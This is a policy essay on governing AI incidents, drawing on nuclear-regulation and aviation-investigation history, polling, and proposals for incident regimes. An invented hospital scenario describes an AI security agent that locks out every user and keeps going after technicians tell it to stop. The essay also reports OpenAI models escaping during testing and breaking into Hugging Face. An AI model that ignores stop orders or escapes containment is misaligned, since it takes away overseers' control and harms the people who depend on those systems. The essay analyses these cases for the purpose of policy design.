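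American voters disagree less about AI rules than about who should write them. In the Navigator Research poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. But in 2025, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar division in February 2026. Trust probably depends on which party holds the White House, so an incident under Trump would give Democrats a reason to attack the government's competence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well.

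In France, an AI incident might start an argument about the EU's role in regulating the technology. Among people who liked the far-right National Rally, 38% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 52% of people who did not like the party.

Poll results like these do not guarantee strong laws, as French opponents of reactors found in the 1970s. How highly people rank an issue against others also matters. In October 2026, only 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with, though the share had tripled since December.

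### Do warning shots produce good policy?

A *warning shot* is an AI incident that alarms the public and officials but leaves time to act against worse ones. Three Mile Island is better evidence that a warning shot can speed up change than that it can start it, because the NRC was already adding dozens of rules a year before the accident happened. Some people who worry about AI see the accident as a hopeful precedent, and much of their reasoning is right. They argue that it changed opinion and led to new rules even though it did little measurable harm and involved a technology few people understood. They attribute this partly to a film that had prepared the public and to the allies antinuclear groups had in other movements.

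CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) raises a different concern, that one disaster could turn the public against AI and let other countries overtake the United States. It cites an estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure is doubtful, since Csereklyei found no worldwide effect. Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, so a backlash against AI is possible, but most countries with large nuclear programmes kept them.

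Other writers doubt that warning shots lead to good policy, or to any policy at all. The Option Space compared past crises and found that they were more likely to produce international agreements when capable institutions already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests were aligned and a solution was ready. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency drafted two binding conventions within five months. AI has no comparable agency. But this argument is about treaties, and Three Mile Island changed domestic rules in the United States without meeting most of these conditions.

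In other fields too, the policy response often doesn't match the harm. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists mad cow disease, which had little to do with genetically modified food but was followed by growing opposition to such food and an effective moratorium on it in the EU. Covid killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, yet the rules for research on viruses did not change significantly. The list mostly contains events that activists managed to use, so it is not a basis for estimating how often warnings fail.

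AI has already had several failures. Digital Spirits describes how attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, an attack that drew little reaction in Washington. It suggests that the Hugging Face attack got more attention partly because the AI companies said it was important.

Even an incident that gets attention may not lead to restraint, because officials could respond to an AI attack by buying more AI for defence. They also tend to use whatever bill or remedy is already prepared, as EU legislators did when they banned nudification tools. After a major incident, a mediocre bill that is already drafted may therefore be more likely to pass than a good one that still has to be written.

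### Where reactors are a poor guide

Delay was an effective way to fight American reactors because, at 10% interest, a delay of almost three years could add nearly a third to the cost of a finished plant. At the same rate, a three-week delay, slightly longer than Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market, adds only about 0.5%. A three-week interruption can still reduce sales, since it takes up about 6% of the selling time of a model that stays competitive for a year. But a lawsuit usually takes much longer than three weeks, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a court ruled.

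A company can still owe damages long after it has withdrawn a product. AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Insurers could act sooner than courts by refusing to cover hospitals or banks that let AI run important systems.

Data centres are much more like reactors. CNAS cites a projection that leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. At 10% interest, each month that sum stood idle would cost about $5.6 billion. Data centres also need land and electricity, which local opponents can contest. People who want to use delay against AI companies may do better by opposing data centres at planning meetings than by suing over a model.

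A government can withdraw a model much faster than it can close a reactor, but only if the developer controls every copy. In June, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend two of the most capable American models for everyone. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that all attempts at control are futile, because most apply in one country and do not reach models that people run on their own computers. This is right about models that users have already downloaded, but it goes too far for the most capable American models, as the June order shows.

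France imports most of the frontier models it uses, so French ministers would have less reason to protect an American developer than they had to protect EDF. They would also have less power over the developer, because EU law limits what France can do alone and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Finally, the two sides in an AI dispute may not agree on what failed. CNAS stresses that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. The National Interest (2026) blames people at OpenAI, who lowered the safety limits for the test, designed the environment and gave the models a tool that could reach the internet. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Governments may want to restrict the models if they see them as the problem, while damages and inspections might be enough to deal with a careless company.

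### An AI failure in French and American hospitals

The following case is invented. In February 2027, hospitals in France and the United States use an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to repair security flaws in their computers. An American company developed it, and a contractor installed it with wider access than the developer recommended. The agent reacts to a suspected intrusion by cancelling every user's password, and it continues after technicians tell it to stop. Forty American hospitals and twelve French ones lose access to their patient records and laboratory results.

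| Hours after the first failure | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | It is 2 a.m. in New York. Night staff switch to paper. | It is 8 a.m. in Paris. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. Managers suspect criminals and call ANSSI. |
| 2–8 | Hospitals call the FBI. A security company notices that all the victims use the same agent. | ANSSI finds no ransom demand. The health ministry opens a crisis centre. |
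| 8–24 | The developer suspends the agent worldwide. Governors and federal officials give conflicting accounts. | A minister says that no patient is in danger. Doctors contradict this on the evening news. |
| 24–48 | The developer reports the incident to California. The Commerce Department considers restricting the underlying model. | The Paris prosecutor opens an investigation. The Commission asks the developer for documents. |
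| 48–72 | State attorneys general tell the company to preserve its records. A patient's family files the first lawsuit. | The government tells public hospitals to disconnect similar agents. It still needs the developer to explain what happened. |

If the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, French hospitals could lose a tool they needed to repair their systems. Schneier on Security notes that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack on it. American officials would also need the developer's help, because CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, has only about $10 million a year.

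Suppose three patients in each country died after delays in treatment, and doctors could not agree whether prompt treatment would have saved them. Within six months, American families and hospitals would probably be suing both the developer and the contractor, who would blame each other. Insurers might require hospitals to keep a person in charge of every such agent, and that could change practice before any new law did.

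Congress would hold hearings quickly but would have perhaps an even chance of passing a law within two years, most likely one on incident reporting. An existing bill would require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. For the worst incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress. Some states would probably act before Congress and restrict AI agents in hospitals.

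France is due to elect a president in April 2027, about two months after this imaginary failure. Few candidates would defend an American company, so the candidates would be more likely to argue about Brussels and buying European software. After the election, ANSSI and the health ministry would probably write new rules for hospitals with little public debate. The Commission would open a formal case, but it has moved slowly on Grok, so it might not decide within a year.

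By early 2029 the developer would have replaced the model several times and settled most of the American lawsuits, perhaps without any court deciding what had caused the deaths. Those lawsuits could still matter in France, because American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, including its messages to foreign governments. If the minister's staff had known about the delayed treatment before the minister said no patient was in danger, the French public might well learn of it from an American court file.

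## Which governance designs would withstand a major incident

A failure like the imaginary one in French and American hospitals would test a governance system's *resilience*. In a resilient system, officials can detect the fault, correct it, keep the public's confidence and avoid an overreaction that does more harm than the fault itself. The system can also survive changes of government and *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A body can do one of these things well and still fail. The AEC's own research, for example, raised doubts about emergency cooling, but the agency tried to hide the results and lost authority.

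### Twelve reactors with the same problem

France's system got a good test in 2021 and 2022, without an accident. During a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor in western France, EDF detected unusual ultrasound signals from pipes that inject water into the reactor in an emergency. The equipment was designed to detect metal fatigue and could not measure the depth of other cracks, so EDF cut out the pipes and examined them in a laboratory. The steel was three centimetres thick and had cracks five to six millimetres deep all the way round.

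The cause was *stress corrosion*, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in contact with water. EDF had not expected it in these pipes, according to *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022), the record of a hearing at OPECST, the French parliament's science office. EDF knew of only one similar case, at the Ohi plant in Japan in 2020. The cracks were between the main cooling circuit and the first valve, where operators could not have isolated a leak.

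EDF shut Civaux 2 and found the same defects, so it also shut the other two reactors of that model, at Chooz in the Ardennes. An inspection then found stress corrosion at Penly 1, a reactor of a different model. In the first half of 2022, twelve of France's 56 reactors were out of service because of the problem.

This would have been almost impossible if reactors failed independently. If each of the 56 had a 2% chance of an unexpected fault at any given time, the chance of twelve or more having one at once would be about one in a billion. A shared design makes it far more likely, because a single mistake can affect many reactors. According to ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026), similar reactors give EDF and the regulator a lot of shared experience, but they raise the risk from a *generic fault*, one that many reactors have in common.

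France was lucky that its reactors were not all alike. Their vulnerability depended most on the layout of the pipes. The 32 smallest reactors, which follow a Westinghouse design, were hardly vulnerable, and the 16 most vulnerable belonged to two later models.

ASN, then the regulator, published its letters to EDF online from January 2022. It carried out more than 40 inspections and in July approved EDF's plan to check the most vulnerable reactors first. IRSN confirmed EDF's calculation that the core of a 1,300-megawatt reactor would not melt even if two of the pipes broke at once. IRSN also publicly pressed EDF to study whether oxygen in the water was making the cracks grow.

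Yves Marignac of Institut négaWatt was more critical at the hearing. About ten reactors had run for 15 to 20 years with cracks that nobody had noticed. EDF had shut all four reactors of the Civaux model as a precaution but had not done the same for the twelve of the Penly 1 model, and Marignac thought this was because the country needed the electricity. That is hard to prove, since checking the worst cases first was also reasonable on technical grounds. But ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a generic fault, and an independent regulator cannot make a government pay for that capacity.

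EDF's *Phénomène de corrosion sous contrainte (CSC) détecté sur une soudure* (2025) reported new stress corrosion at Civaux 2, on pipes that EDF had already repaired, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By early 2026, inspections had found more than 80 significant cracks across the fleet, some serious enough to cast doubt on the strength of the pipe. ASNR considers the situation under control because EDF now knows which pipes are vulnerable and can measure the cracks.

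AI models are even more standardised than reactors, since everyone who uses a model through its developer depends on the same weights. A fault could affect hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day. The developer could also send out a fix within a day, whereas EDF needed months and had to bring in welders from North America. But organisations that rely on one model would have no substitute while it was switched off.

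### Separate accident investigators

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) officially determines why a plane crashed. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. According to Pielke's *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board*, Congress made the board fully independent seven years later because the board might have to investigate the department's own agencies, including the FAA.

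NTSB investigators travel to the site, read flight and maintenance records and interview staff. The board then publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes. It cannot order these changes, but the Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from investigators.

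Flying has become much safer since the 1960s. In the undergraduate thesis *Divided by Design*, Woolard (2026) argues that separating regulation from investigation was necessary for this. The claim is plausible but hard to show, because aircraft and training also improved over the same years.

A good accident investigator does not guarantee a good rule. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA raised the experience required of co-pilots to 1,500 hours, as Congress had demanded, even though both pilots of that flight already had more than 2,000.

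The NTSB has been hard to copy in other fields. People first called for a similar board for computer security in 1991, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, but there was none until the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

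### Six designs compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based mainly on the French and American record.

| Design | Detects failure | Corrects it | Keeps public authority | Avoids overreaction | Survives capture or a new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body that promotes and regulates (AEC, CEA) | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Weak |
| Independent regulator open to court challenge (NRC) | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed |
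| Independent authority with a duty to inform the public (ASN, ASNR) | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| Industry peer oversight (INPO) | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Mixed |
| Peer review between countries (European stress tests) | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong |
| Separate accident investigator (NTSB) | Strong | Weak | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |

The designs differ in how well they detect problems. The AEC had the experts to find its cooling problem but also a motive to hide it. Under the NRC, outsiders had a reason to look for mistakes because they could use them in hearings and lawsuits. ASN depended heavily on EDF's inspections, which missed the cracks for years. INPO's visitors know what a well-run plant looks like, but the NRC, not INPO, caught operators sleeping at Peach Bottom. During the European stress tests, governments refused to let the Commission inspect plants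 or see the original data. The NTSB's strength is its access to evidence, but it usually investigates after something has gone wrong.

These institutions differ in their power to get safety problems corrected. Promoters sometimes fix problems themselves, as EDF and the CEA's experts did when they added sand filters. The NRC can order changes, but its commissioners dropped several proposals after Fukushima. ASN dealt quickly with the cracked pipes, yet the last of the equipment it required after Fukushima is not due until 2040. INPO can embarrass a company but cannot close its plant. Foreign reviewers and accident investigators can only recommend changes.

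**Public authority.** Secrecy did the most damage to public authority. It discredited the AEC, and because INPO keeps its ratings private, they can do little to reassure the public. The NRC lost some authority when people read the transcripts of its meetings about Three Mile Island, though it remained the regulator. European reviewers benefit from being outsiders, but few people have heard of them. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *To Avoid the Next Disaster*, the NTSB's effectiveness rests on its reputation because it has no regulatory power. The rating for the French authority, ASN, is the least certain in the table because France has not had a major accident since ASN began work.

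These governance designs differ in how well they prevent overreaction to an accident. A body that promotes an industry is unlikely to overreact, but if it conceals problems, the later reaction may be stronger. The American system gives local governments ways to block a plant, and a county used them to help keep the finished Shoreham plant from opening. French officials shut and repaired cracked reactors without turning the problem into a dispute over nuclear power as a whole. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations relies on persuasion, so it cannot shut down an entire industry. The European stress tests did not restrain Germany, which decided to close its reactors without waiting for the final results. The National Transportation Safety Board can explain a crash calmly, but Congress can still write the wrong rule.

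A governance design has to withstand capture by industry and changes of government. An agency that promotes an industry is close to it from the start, and the three AI bills in Congress risk repeating this problem by putting a regulator in the Commerce Department. The NRC kept its legal powers in 2025 but lost some of its independence from the White House. The French government took more than a year to merge ASN and IRSN, and parliament added safeguards. No president can dismiss INPO's staff, but INPO belongs to the companies it inspects. Peer review between countries withstands these pressures best because no single government controls the reviewers. The NTSB has lasted for more than half a century under its own statute, while the Cyber Safety Review Board, created only by executive order, lasted three years.

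### When governments learn from a crisis

*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, examines why some crises lead to real reform and others only to changes that disguise inaction. Some crises lead to hardly any change, and in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be examples. They also point out that the American acid rain programme of 1990 did not follow a crisis.

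Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from the same project, lists what makes significant change more likely:

- Officials have already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked.
- The harm is severe, with clear victims and villains.
- People think that the same thing could happen to them.
- Someone tells a convincing story about what went wrong.
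- Several similar crises happen, so that policy ideas improve each time.

The nuclear record partly supports this. The French transparency law of 2006 revived a bill that an earlier government had prepared but not passed. After Three Mile Island, French officials could resist a public reckoning by saying their reactors were different, an excuse the NRC did not have. An accident's severity is a poorer guide to the regulatory response, since Three Mile Island did little measurable harm but led to many changes.

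*Policy Shock* mostly covers crises that were followed by some regulatory change, so it is better evidence of what kinds of change crises produce than of how often they produce any. Balleisen says real change often takes a decade or more, and tentatively classifies the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as limited or cosmetic.

*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), another presentation from the project, distinguishes learning to prepare for a crisis from preparing to learn from one. Governments usually appoint a special commission after a disaster, as Carter did in 1979. Such a commission has to find staff while evidence is disappearing, and it closes before anyone knows whether its advice worked. A permanent investigator avoids both problems. But a Duke University team that studied the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board, its counterpart for chemical accidents, concluded that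 some standing agencies are more effective than others (described in Bass Connections' *Learning from Disaster*).

Scholars of finance disagree about whether crises produce bad laws. Romano, in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, finds that major American banking laws passed after crises came out of unusual political conditions that favoured large increases in regulation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the view that financial laws are typically crisis-driven and hasty. It argues that many kinds of events lead to them, and that each law depends on one determined promoter and a temporary coalition. Even if Romano is right about the politics, a large increase in regulation isn't necessarily a mistake, though it does make a later review more valuable.

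### Three plans for AI emergencies

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows most directly from nuclear power and aviation. The plan has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with test results, that the model does not create an unacceptable danger. One claim might be that it cannot help a novice attack a power grid.
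2. **Rapid response.** The developer reports any event that weakens one of these claims within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency coordinates the effort to contain the harm.
3. **Hardening.** The agency investigates, with access to the model and the developer's records, and can order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

The most useful part is the definition of an incident, because it includes near misses. NRC rules also cover near misses. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that part of its backup containment had been inoperable for eight hours, although no accident was under way. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires reporting only after someone has been hurt.

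Ortega admits that the definition rewards developers for making as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government review each case before release. A bigger gap is that the plan covers only models already open to the public. It would exclude the OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they escaped during testing. Ortega also cites the NTSB and the FAA as precedents, but would have one agency both investigate and order changes. That agency would have to judge its own earlier decisions, the conflict that led Congress to make the NTSB independent.

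*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from disaster management, which Chinese law divides into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The paper recommends that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards, which would apply once tests showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Reactor licences similarly set limits at which operators must shut the reactor down.

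This plan is mainly for the first two stages. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it would help less once prevention had failed. It also depends on choosing the right thresholds, and reactor designers had left the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island off their list. Outsiders also cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold if the test results stay secret. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results.

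Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine incidents in which AI systems escape human oversight in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the think tank RAND. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, escalation procedures, regular exercises and protection for employees who report problems. French authorities began similar exercises for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl.

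Their main recommendations divide the work between developers, government departments and AI safety institutes, without naming one body that could order a shutdown. They recommend only that governments "consider" mandatory reporting. The emergency plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant depended on local officials who refused to take part. An AI plan that relies on cooperation could fail in the same way if a developer disagreed about the danger.

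### Open challenge or insulation

Supporters of open challenge argue that institutions rarely expose their own worst mistakes. The AEC and the French radiation service both held back unwelcome results. By the time outside experts saw the French records, many people had concluded that the state lied about nuclear power, and correct statements could not easily change their minds.

Supporters of insulating experts from challenge reply that challenges do harm even when they are wrong, as American utilities found when disputes delayed their plants and the rules kept changing. Insulated experts may also find it easier to admit a problem. For example, EDF could shut four reactors as a precaution without risking a lawsuit over its other reactors.

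These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because critics can have the power to expose a mistake without the power to stop a project. During the stress-corrosion shutdowns, the French public could read letters from the regulator, ASN, and watch critics question EDF, but no critic could keep a reactor closed. This openness exposed a good deal without making the rules unstable. Its weakness was that EDF and ASN could listen to Marignac's complaint and still keep to their plan.

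The balance should probably be different for AI. A short delay costs the developer of a finished model far less than it cost a utility, so governments can give critics more power over the release of a model than over a half-built reactor or data centre. Secrecy is easier to justify for AI than it was for reactors, because criminals could exploit some flaws if they were published. That reason no longer applies once a flaw has been fixed.

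### What to agree before an incident

No design in the table is strong on all five tests, so a government would do better to combine several. A regulator with legal powers could order changes, a separate investigator could check the regulator's work as well as the company's, and a body like INPO could spread practical lessons between developers. Four rules would help these bodies work together, and all four are easier to write before anyone knows which company they will hurt.

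What happened to the cyber board suggests that an AI incident investigator needs its own statute and budget. It also needs the right to demand records. Crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, but an AI developer may replace a model within weeks, so the law should require developers to keep the logs and an exact copy of the model involved. A French investigator would need evidence held in the United States, and could get it quickly only under an agreement made beforehand.

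**Reporting duties.** Developers should report near misses, including those during testing. But a 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer notices a problem, and OpenAI apparently didn't know its models had escaped until the victim told it. Victims and users therefore need a way to report too. The regulator could keep the technical details secret until there is a fix, then publish what happened by a set date.

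Officials should be able to withdraw a dangerous model at once, but the emergency order could expire after, say, 30 days unless they published their reasons and a court could review them. This limit would not have affected the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which lasted 18 days, but it would have stopped the government from keeping them in force indefinitely without explaining why.

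**Scheduled reviews for permanent rules.** IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* discusses planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators decide in advance when they will revisit a rule and what evidence they will collect. France does a slow version of this by reviewing its reactors every ten years. AI rules would need a review every year or two.

Expiry dates are riskier for rules meant to be permanent, because an industry can wait for public attention to fade and then lobby against renewal. They can still work, as with the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed for ten years and has renewed several times. Congress used the 1975 renewal to begin shifting the cost of accident cover from the government to the industry. Reactors licensed before an expiry date kept their protection, so investors did not have to rely on Congress renewing the Act. AI rules could similarly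 let a company rely on an approval it already has, unless new evidence shows that a model is dangerous.
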